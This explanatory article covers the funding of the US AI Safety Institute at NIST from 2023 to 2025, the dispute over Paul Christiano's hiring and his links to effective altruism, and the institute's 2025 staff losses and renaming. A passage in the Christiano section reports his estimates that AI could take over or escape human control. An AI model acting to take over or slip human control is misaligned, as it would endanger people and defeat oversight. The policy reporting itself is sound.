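# Funding the US AI Safety Institute at NIST and its 2025 renaming as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

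## How the institute was set up and paid for, 2023 to 2024

The US AI Safety Institute was a federal body that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on their risks. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it took a third name in autumn 2026. Its budget was small from the start. In 2024, politicians and journalists often quoted a spending ceiling as if it were a grant, or credited the institute with money meant for all of NIST's work on AI.

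Congress created NIST in 1901. The agency keeps the country's reference measurements, such as the kilogram and the official time, and its scientists help industry write technical standards. In *An Overview of the Budget Proposal*, her testimony to the House Science Committee as NIST's director, Locascio described the agency's "unique non-regulatory role". The institute inherited that role, so it could test a company's model only if the company agreed, and companies were free to ignore the guidelines it published.

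The institute's tasks came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required NIST to write benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do and guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In a June 2024 presentation, NIST (2024) described the institute's mission as advancing the science of AI safety and getting people to adopt it. Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director.

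No law established the institute. S. 4178 (U.S. Senate, 2024) included a section on an AI Safety Institute, but Congress never passed it. The institute therefore rested only on an executive order and a departmental announcement, and a later administration could change either without Congress's approval.

### How federal money reaches such a body

Before the President sends Congress the annual budget request, agencies such as NIST agree on their parts of it with their departments and the White House budget office. The House and Senate appropriations committees then each write a bill, and the two chambers negotiate a common text. The President's request is not binding, as the National Law Review noted in writing about the 2024 budget round.

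Congress can pass an authorization to set up a program and can name a sum for it there, but the money itself comes through an appropriation, a different kind of law. The institute had no authorization of its own, and NIST could pay for it only out of the general account that funds the agency's laboratories.

Most of NIST's research money arrives in one large account, and the appropriations committees issue an explanatory statement on how they expect the agency to divide it. The statement's wording affects how much NIST must spend on an activity, but it doesn't change the account's total. "Not less than" a given sum sets a floor, while "up to" sets a ceiling and lets the agency spend less, or in principle nothing.

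### Fiscal 2024: permission to move $10 million

In the spring of 2023, NIST requested about $1.6 billion for fiscal 2024. Locascio's testimony listed an increase of $5.0 million for AI, to pay for more technical experts and for testbeds, which are controlled set-ups for comparing AI systems. The request contained nothing for the institute, which the Commerce Department announced that November, after the fiscal year had begun.

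Four senators tried to fill the gap by asking the appropriators for $10 million in a letter of 5 January 2024 (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). They were the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and the Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell. They understood that NIST would spend the money on specialists in red-teaming and capability evaluation, a joint research center for evaluation methods, and a consortium to involve companies and universities in the institute's work.

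Congress finished the bill in March, more than five months into the fiscal year, as part of a $460 billion package of six spending bills, the Ripon Advance reported. It allowed NIST "up to $10 million" for the institute. Soon afterward, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the four senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" without mentioning that this was a maximum.

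NIST's own account of where the money would come from is less cheerful. Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides from the acting head of the agency's program office, described the $10 million as a reprogramming of base research funds, that is, a transfer from work that NIST was already doing. The slides break down NIST's budget as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | Fiscal 2023, enacted | Fiscal 2024, enacted | Fiscal 2025, requested |
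|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 62.5 | 222.8 | 0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 |
| Earmarks for construction | 332.3 | 80.2 | 0 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 |

The table shows that NIST's research account grew from $953.0 million to $1,080.0 million in fiscal 2024, while the part its laboratories could use shrank by $33.3 million. The difference is due to earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects. These projects were outside NIST, so the agency only passed the money on.

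Congress gave the institute no new money, so its $10 million, about 1.2% of that $857.2 million, had to come out of NIST's existing laboratory funding. If NIST used the full allowance, it had $847.2 million left for all its other laboratory work, which was $43.3 million, or nearly 5%, less than the year before.

Accounts differ on how deeply Congress cut NIST. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, spoke of a "devastating" 10% cut, according to Nextgov's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding* (2024). Other reports put it at nearly 12%. The slides show a 10.3% fall in the total, but more than half of that was a drop in earmarks, which NIST would not have spent on itself. Without the earmarks, the agency lost about $75 million, or 6%, all of it from the laboratories and buildings.

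### An agency short of staff and repairs

NIST's buildings were already in poor shape. At the direction of Congress, the agency had commissioned a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study committee found frequent power and climate-control failures and rampant water leaks, and blamed years of insufficient funding, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In March 2024, days before Congress settled the budget, the Washington Post described black mold, repeated blackouts and thin staffing at the Maryland and Colorado campuses. The Post had spoken to more than a dozen current and former employees, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The backlog of deferred maintenance was over $1 billion, according to Szakal's slides. Congress nonetheless cut NIST's facilities money by about a third, from $130.0 million to $87.8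 million.

After the fiscal 2024 cut, NIST froze hiring, took on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and pared back some programs (Taylor 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). Locascio told the House Science Committee that May that some of the students and postdocs it let go had been working on standards for electric vehicles and for clinical and biological measurement (Axios 2024). Locascio also said that NIST was on track to meet its deadlines under the executive order, but that things would be "very, very tough moving forward" without additional funding for the institute. Asked whether a further 6% cut, then proposed by House Republicans, would lead to job losses, Locascio said that NIST would "have to consider that" (FedScoop, *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*).

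NIST was starting a new program in a year when it had trouble keeping its old ones going. An agency head asking for a larger budget has every reason to emphasize such problems, but the National Academies had no such stake, and their findings on the buildings predate the argument over AI.

### A down payment, and the next instalment

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called the allowance a "strong down payment" on the executive order in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that wanted the new institute to succeed, argued that hiring leading researchers and building first-rate tests would take much more than the government had so far allocated. It noted that Britain had started its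 own institute with over ten times as much. The two views are compatible if the allowance was a first installment, with more money to follow.

The administration asked for more money in March 2024. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) proposed to raise spending on AI research, standards and testing by $47.7 million, from $35.0 million to $82.7 million, and the number of positions from 28 to 72. The new posts included 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. Pay and benefits would have taken only about $5.7 million in the first year. More than half of the increase, about $27 million, was for grants and research contracts, so NIST evidently planned to pay outsiders to do much of the work. It promised to evaluate three benchmarks on new AI testbeds in 2025, rising to twelve in 2029, and expected to evaluate none without the increase.

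NIST's budget submission divides the $47.7 million between the institute and a broader program of AI research, standards and testing, which included help for organizations using NIST's existing guidance on AI risk, but gives no amount for either. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter nevertheless reported that the institute would receive $50 million. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, praised the same figure in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) while asking for more. The $50 million is most likely the whole AI increase, rounded up and credited to the institute alone. The White House budget gave a larger figure, $65 million, but that covered AI work across the Commerce Department. The safest reading is that the institute could have gained at most $47.7 million, and that its actual share would have been smaller.

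The request drew unusually broad support. On 23 April 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety, Public Knowledge and BSA, a software trade association, sent the appropriators a joint letter asking Congress to fund the increase in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). More than 80 organizations signed it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. They shared an interest in an agency that could measure AI systems credibly without regulating them, though they would have agreed on little else in AI policy. The signatories warned that budget cuts and buildings in disrepair were undermining the agency.

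### What the two committees proposed

In July, the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee instead proposed cutting NIST's budget. Its report on the bill, House Appropriations Committee (2024), recommended $1,415 million, which was $45 million less than in fiscal 2024 and $83.5 million less than the administration wanted. The research account was slightly above the request, at $1,003 million, but only because it included earmarks. The Computing Research Association (2024) calculated that, excluding earmarks, the bill cut NIST's research money by 11.7%.

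The House committee expressed general support for AI research "within NIST's core mission objectives" and encouraged work on AI and biosecurity, including red-teaming. It also allowed up to the requested amount for research on critical and emerging technologies, a category that could have covered some of the AI increase. The committee's report does not name the institute in its passages on AI. The committee probably wanted neither to end the institute nor to expand it, since it explicitly opposed NIST's diversity initiative but not the institute, and gave no figure for the institute's funding.

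The Democratic-controlled Senate committee approved its own bill on 25 July with votes from both parties. The bill proposed $1.53 billion for NIST, 4.8% more than in fiscal 2024. According to the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024), NIST's research money without earmarks would have grown by over 13%. The committee praised the creation of the institute and provided up to the requested level for AI research, standards, testing and the institute together. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the bill "fully funds" the request for the institute. That slightly overstates it, because the committee had again set a ceiling shared by the institute and NIST's other AI work. This time, though, the bill would have increased the account that the money came from.

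Neither bill became law. Public Knowledge (2025) noted that the stopgap act of March 2025 extended the existing "up to $10 million" arrangement through the end of September 2025.

### Money from another pocket

In July 2024 the institute received $10 million from outside NIST's appropriation. The award came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. The General Services Administration (GSA)'s *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) justified the award on the grounds that other agencies had no standard way to evaluate an AI system before using it. The institute would build evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, and issue guidance. GSA said this work would save the government billions of dollars, but gave no calculation. The Technology Modernization Fund's *2024 Annual Report*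 (2024) described the institute as a central resource to help agencies adopt AI responsibly.

This award brought the institute's known funding to at most $20 million, including up to $10 million from NIST's own account. The award was a one-off. The Technology Modernization Fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, lists it as money from the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief law of 2021, and the General Services Administration was already warning that this source had nearly run out. The undated page also shows that the fund had transferred all $10 million and that NIST had obligated $6,229,842 of it, or legally committed that amount to contracts, salaries or other costs. This is one of the few figures for the institute that show money committed rather than requested or allowed.

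Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, welcomed the award but told FedScoop, in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, that "truly investing in AI safety requires consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had asked for an additional $10 million for the institute in the previous appropriations round but did not get it. A one-time award can pay for a contract or a batch of tests, but an agency that has just come through a hiring freeze will hesitate to hire permanent staff with money it cannot expect to receive again.

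### What the institute did in 2024

NIST's budget papers give no headcount for the institute. The closest figure is 28 positions across the agency's whole AI portfolio before any increase, and some of those people worked on other things. The institute recruited from outside, and one hire, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, became the subject of a dispute. Its consortium grew much faster than its staff could have, reaching more than 200 companies and organizations by the summer.

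NIST also awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a cooperative research center on AI. The center resembles the joint research center that the four senators had described in January, but NIST announced the award as its own rather than the institute's, so the money may not have come from the institute's $10 million.

On 29 August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research, testing and evaluation. These were its first agreements with AI developers and its most visible achievement of the year, and they cost relatively little.

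## The dispute over hires linked to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Two disputes in the institute's first six months involved people or organizations close to the movement. One was about a possible research grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and the other was about the hiring of Paul Christiano.

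### The House letter on research grants

On 14 December 2023, about six weeks after President Biden's executive order, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to Locascio. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren led the group. They expected the institute to make grants to organizations outside the government, and they doubted that AI safety research was good enough. Its findings were "often self-referential", they wrote, and lacked the quality that comes from revising work in response to expert criticism. Researchers also disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), the members wanted NIST to avoid funding research that does little to reduce risks, relies on invalid evaluation methods, or is kept secret by companies.

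The members wanted NIST to award the money transparently, to hold recipients to the standards of other federally funded research, and to brief them on the process. They did not ask it to drop its plans. They also warned against haste because good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). This warning was hard to reconcile with the tight deadlines the executive order had given NIST.

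Politico reported that the members had also criticized NIST for failing to announce a competitive process for the grants. VentureBeat later wrote that the complaint centered on a potential grant to RAND, quoting Politico's description of the think tank as tied to tech billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism. The members' press release mentions neither RAND nor effective altruism, and the objections stated in it would have applied to any recipient.

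RAND drew attention partly because of its funding. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation, gave RAND $16 million for work on potential risks from advanced AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this in a September 2024 letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). A NIST grant could therefore have put public money into research that a donor with a stake in an AI company was already supporting.

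NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would "respond through the appropriate channels", according to a WIRED story reposted by AIPressRoom. On 19 December NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for evaluating and red-teaming AI models. The request made its work more open, but WIRED could not establish whether the letter had prompted it. Congress had not yet appropriated any money for the institute, so an early grant would have had to come from NIST's general research funds. In March 2024 VentureBeat still described the RAND grant as potential.

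### Reports of a staff revolt

On 7 March 2024, the same week Schumer announced the institute's $10 million, VentureBeat reported an "internal crisis" at NIST. It said staff members and scientists had threatened to resign because they expected Christiano to get an important post at the institute. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, a view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity.

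The evidence for this was thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources who it said had "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. One source alleged that the hiring process was rushed and that nobody had known of it until that day. VentureBeat also wrote that the choice was "said to come directly from" Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, without making clear who had said so. It asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but published before any of them replied.

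The same article quoted a defender of the hire, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work the executive order had assigned to NIST, which included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. On X he added that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon", because the order's timelines required it. But he understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive, because they were used to "highly grounded" measurement and the institute was to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped that Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove out some of the agency's best scientists.

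Raimondo went ahead with the appointment and announced it in April. Ars Technica's article on the announcement called VentureBeat's report "controversial" and mentioned "rumors" that NIST staff opposed the hire. It repeated the alleged threats to resign but named nobody who had resigned. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quoted the article at length.

### Christiano's appointment and record

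Christiano became head of AI safety on 16 April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named four other leaders at the same time:

- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, who had run research programs at two government agencies for advanced research and headed an AI division at the University of Southern California
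- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, a Commerce Department manager
- Rob Reich, senior advisor, a political scientist at Stanford who works on ethics and technology
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, who had worked on AI policy at the White House and earlier at NIST

The five newcomers joined Kelly and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi. Judging by the department's biographies, Christiano was the only one of the five whose career had been in technical AI safety research.

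Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people want. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The technique became a standard part of building chatbots. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, where he started a project to test companies' models from the outside. That project is now METR, an independent evaluator, so he had already built an organization that did much the same work as the institute was meant to do.

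Christiano had ties to effective altruism and to Anthropic, one of the companies that the institute would test. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he was involved in effective altruism in the 2010s, as was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, with whom he lived for a time. Christiano also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and left it when he joined the institute in 2024. The trust seat was a plainer conflict of interest for someone who would test Anthropic's models than any opinion about the far future, but VentureBeat's sources objected to his associations with effective altruism and longtermism.

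Headlines about Christiano's appointment called him an "AI doomer" who saw a 50% chance that AI would end in doom. The figure comes from a 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, which Ars Technica quoted more fully. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that kills people at "something like" 10% to 20%. Overall, he said, "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. The higher figure assumed that human-level AI had already been built, and it covered more than a takeover.

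Christiano has continued to give such estimates. In September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs, without a model that could make them precise or stable. By mid-November, he was saying that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was "more like" 10% than 1%, as *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reported. The same month, he compared the odds to a coin flip, but only if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins 2026) opened with the coin flip comparison and mentioned the condition only later.

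### The arguments for and against

NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so its influence depends on companies' trust in its measurements. Critics thought that a head of AI safety who had made such forecasts would damage that trust and encourage speculation in place of science. They also worried about priorities. VentureBeat summarized a common complaint that effective altruism's concern with human extinction draws attention away from risks people can already measure, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity failures. The House members' doubts about grants support this concern, because an agency can hardly measure "safety" reliably while experts disagree about what the word covers.

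Christiano's shifting estimates give the critics some support, since nobody can check such estimates against data. But according to his NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job was to design and run tests of advanced models, advise others on running them, and contribute guidance on reducing the risks. The job was not to make forecasts, and other scientists can repeat a test and criticize its design whatever the tester believes about the future.

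Christiano's defenders relied mainly on his technical standing. Raimondo said the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer", and few people in early 2024 had tested the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Kaushik's claim about chemical and biological weapons needs some qualification, because Christiano is a computer scientist. He knew how to test what a model can do, but the institute would need other specialists to judge whether an answer about a pathogen was dangerous.

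The small pool of candidates is a good reason to hire from the field, but it also explains the House members' concern. If most of the experienced people know one another and share funders, they may also overlook the same problems, and a government body that recruits only among them will not notice. Most of the new members of the institute's leadership team came from elsewhere, which partly reduced this risk. Publishing the test methods so that outsiders could find faults in them would also have helped.

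Cruz objected more to the specialists' funding than to their beliefs. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, he complained about AI specialists on temporary loan from universities and think tanks, and saw "reasonable concerns" that they were shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders. The Washington Examiner, which investigated one such arrangement at the White House, noted that a tie to a donor does not prove the donor dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. It also reported a worry that this support gives the preferences of the wealthy more weight in policy debates. That worry fairly describes the problem with RAND, and would apply even if everyone involved were sincere.

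### Did the ties change the institute's work or its budget?

The institute's emphasis on national security predates Christiano. Biden's order set NIST's tasks in October 2023, six months before Christiano's appointment, and there is no earlier testing program to compare with the work he led. He had been involved with the first two developers to sign agreements with the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI. They were also two of the country's leading developers, so any head of AI safety would probably have started with them.

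If people close to effective altruism influenced the institute's agenda, they more likely did so through the executive order than through hires. Cruz argued in his letter that RAND had an outsized part in drafting the order, especially section 4, which contains the instructions to NIST on AI safety. He said the order adopted all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress a month earlier. A RAND spokesperson said the think tank had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that its staff had supplied substantial written drafts. Either way, RAND had some influence on the text, though the White House chose what to accept. Other parts of Cruz's letter are weaker. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, though its money came mainly from one couple, and he presented AI safety standards as a scheme to censor Americans.

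There is no sign that the dispute affected the budget in 2024. Schumer announced the $10 million on the day of VentureBeat's report, too early for the story to have influenced the negotiations. In July, three months after the appointment, the Senate committee was willing to allow the administration's full AI request, and the House committee raised no objection to the institute. Stevens and Obernolte, who had signed the December letter, sought extra money for the institute. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the allocation was still $10 million a year in November 2026. Some appropriators may have privately held the dispute against the institute, but the pressure on NIST's whole budget is enough to explain why Congress gave the institute no more in 2024.

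### Christiano under the Trump administration

Christiano stayed in government after the administration that hired him ended. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation said he had government experience "spanning two administrations" and called him a current senior tech advisor at CAISI, the renamed institute. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described the advisory role as a past one, and Financial News wrote that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. The foundation's account is the most credible because the foundation also promised that he would recuse himself from certain work as an advisor, which would have been pointless if he had already left. He had therefore moved from head of AI safety to an advisory role at some point before September 2026.

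By that time, hostility to effective altruism had become part of the administration's politics. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the administration attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", and Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described a campaign to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". Collin Burns had already lost his job as CAISI's director in April 2026, after less than a week. The Washington Post's sources said that officials had pushed him out for having worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict, according to a summary in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*. Effective altruism was not the reported reason, and Christiano, who had ties to both the movement and Anthropic, kept a role.

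Christiano's move to OpenAI's board revived the question of conflicts of interest. Some observers told Financial News that AI companies might be recruiting officials to influence regulation. Under the terms the foundation announced, Christiano would take no part in government work on OpenAI or in any model evaluations, which had been the main part of his job when NIST hired him.

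## Staff cuts, proposed budget cuts and the new name in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it by a separate announcement. Locascio had left NIST at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's director, left on 5 February. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the administration's plans for the AI Safety Institute were unclear.

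At an international AI summit in Paris that month, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The institute's staff had not been invited, according to Axios (2025). Days later Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would stop working on bias and disinformation. Some members of Congress also wanted to rename the American institute. Obernolte, who had sought extra money for it a year earlier, said in February that he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

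### Dismissals planned and dismissals made

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 probationary employees. Such employees are typically in their first year or two in a job, including some recently promoted, and an agency can dismiss them more easily than established staff. The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, NIST's program to bring semiconductor manufacturing to the United States. NIST would have lost about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees.

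Axios wrote that the cuts meant the institute "is gutted". That fear was reasonable because the institute was little more than a year old and most of its staff were still on probation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) more cautiously reported that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". It said some employees had already heard that they would lose their jobs, but officials had not decided how many people to dismiss.

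Advocates of AI safety protested at once. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, said that "the savings would be trivial" and the harm to national security immense (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). He was right about the savings, since the institute's funding was capped at $10 million. The plan also fitted poorly with the confirmation testimony of Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, who had praised NIST's scientists for their understanding of AI and said he wanted "light-touch" standards that the rest of the world would adopt.

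On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15% of the number planned. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and 31 elsewhere in the agency. Axios reported that none of the 73 were technical staff. If that is correct, the AI Safety Institute's researchers kept their jobs, though it may have lost some administrators.

A court ruling may explain part of the difference. A federal court in California had just found that the government's personnel office had no authority to order other agencies to dismiss people, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). NIST was not among the agencies the ruling covered, but the personnel office then revised its guidance to clarify that it was not requiring any agency to dismiss people.

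Many more people left NIST voluntarily. In June, Szakal reported that the agency had about 420 fewer employees as of May. He attributed this to the probationary dismissals and three voluntary programs: early retirement, buyouts, and deferred resignation, which let people resign and stay on full pay for several months. He did not say how many people had used each program. If none of the 73 dismissed employees had returned by then, roughly 350 people had left voluntarily.

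Zhang (2026) analyzed the personnel office's data in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* and found that more than 700 people left NIST in 2025. NIST's workforce shrank by 17%, while the federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10%. Only about 80 of those who left NIST had taken deferred resignation, though the data may not yet have included everyone who accepted the offer. NIST completed no formal layoffs. The administration froze hiring in January, so the agency could replace few of the people it lost.

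It is unknown how many of the 700 came from the institute, but its parent agency, NIST, was in disorder. In June 2025 NIST had an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, and six of the seven leadership changes he presented that month in *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025) were also acting appointments.

### New wording for the institute's partners

Reports appeared in the spring that NIST had told the institute's partners to drop terms such as "AI safety". According to a WIRED story summarized in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST had changed the agreement that companies, universities and other organizations sign when they join the institute's consortium. It had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to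 look for bias and discrimination in what models produce.

Smith, who teaches responsible AI at Berkeley, argued against the change and relied on WIRED for the facts. Other sources support parts of the account. NIST's original call for members listed "responsible AI" among the expertise it wanted. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the President's directive against "ideological bias" in AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

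On this evidence, NIST rewrote its description of what it wanted from its partners. Nothing in Smith's summary suggests that NIST forbade them to use the words or to study fairness independently. The change still mattered, because members contribute their experts' time to the consortium, and a university group working on discrimination would now have had less reason to join.

### The institute's money for fiscal 2025

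Congress funded the rest of the fiscal year that began in October 2024 with a continuing resolution instead of a regular budget. The resolution, the *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025*, became law on 15 March.

Three of its provisions determined what NIST could spend. Section 1101 continued the previous year's funding under the same conditions. Section 1111 cancelled the 2024 earmarks. Section 1301 set NIST's research account at $857,159,000, the amount the agency's laboratories had received in fiscal 2024, excluding earmarks. The institute's allowance of "up to $10 million" therefore carried over, as Public Knowledge had noted, and NIST did not get the increase for AI that the Biden administration had requested.

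The act also gave the Commerce Department 45 days to submit a spending plan. According to Szakal's June slides, NIST planned to put $10.0 million of its basic research funding into AI and $8.0 million into quantum science. The slide on AI covers research, testing methods, guidance and standards, but doesn't mention the institute. A year earlier, NIST had put its existing AI spending at $35.0 million, so the $10.0 million is very unlikely to have been its whole AI program. It was most likely the institute's funding under a more general heading, possibly shared with other AI work at NIST. This was only a plan, and the slides still listed an estimated date for Congress to approve it.

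The institute probably also had some money left from 2024. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) shows that the General Services Administration transferred $5.7 million to NIST for IT modernization in fiscal 2024, and that the same amount was uncommitted at the end of that year. This looks like the first part of the institute's $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs. If so, NIST did not start committing the award money until October 2024 or later, and the institute had more to spend in fiscal 2025 than its allowance.

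### The request for fiscal 2026

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed much deeper cuts to NIST than any that Congress had made. NIST requested $831.9 million. Its own submission called this a decrease of about $628 million, while MeriTalk reported a cut of $325 million. Both are correct. NIST compared the request with fiscal 2024, when its budget had included about $303 million in earmarks, and MeriTalk compared it with fiscal 2025, when there were none. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from NIST's submission and a later budget table by Szakal:

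| | Fiscal 2024, enacted | Fiscal 2025, enacted | Fiscal 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, without earmarks | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 |
| Earmarks for research and construction | 303.1 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,156.9 | 831.9 |

The smaller figure, $325 million, is the better measure of what NIST stood to lose because it excludes the earmarks. Of that, $175 million came from abolishing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps American manufacturers adopt new technology. The other $150 million came from research, a 17.5% cut to the account that also funded the institute.

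NIST proposed to eliminate 556 of the 2,499 laboratory positions it had in fiscal 2024. Some of the 556 were already vacant, so the proposal would partly have made the departures of early 2025 permanent. Adding the proposed cuts to those departures would therefore count some losses twice.

In its budget proposal, NIST named AI as a priority and justified cuts elsewhere as a way to invest in AI and quantum science. The laboratory programs it wanted to reduce or end included atomic spectroscopy, firearm forensics, health science and standards for health IT, but not AI. However, NIST requested no increase for any program, and its research account was to shrink by $150 million, so protecting AI would have depended on its managers finding the savings in other laboratories. Congress later rejected most of the proposal.

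### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

On 3 June, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute had no power to regulate. He also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025), who writes on AI policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

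CAISI would remain inside NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, as the institute had done, and could now make them with outside evaluators too. It would also write guidelines and help industry draft voluntary standards. The institute had done similar work, but the new guidelines would cover the security of AI systems, a narrower subject than safety.

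CAISI would lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had also listed radiological and nuclear dangers, but their absence here may mean little, since the list only gives examples. The word "demonstrable" was probably deliberate, because critics of the institute had complained in 2024 that it would spend its time on hypothetical risks. The wording let the administration distance itself from that reputation while keeping tests that Christiano and his colleagues had been hired to run.

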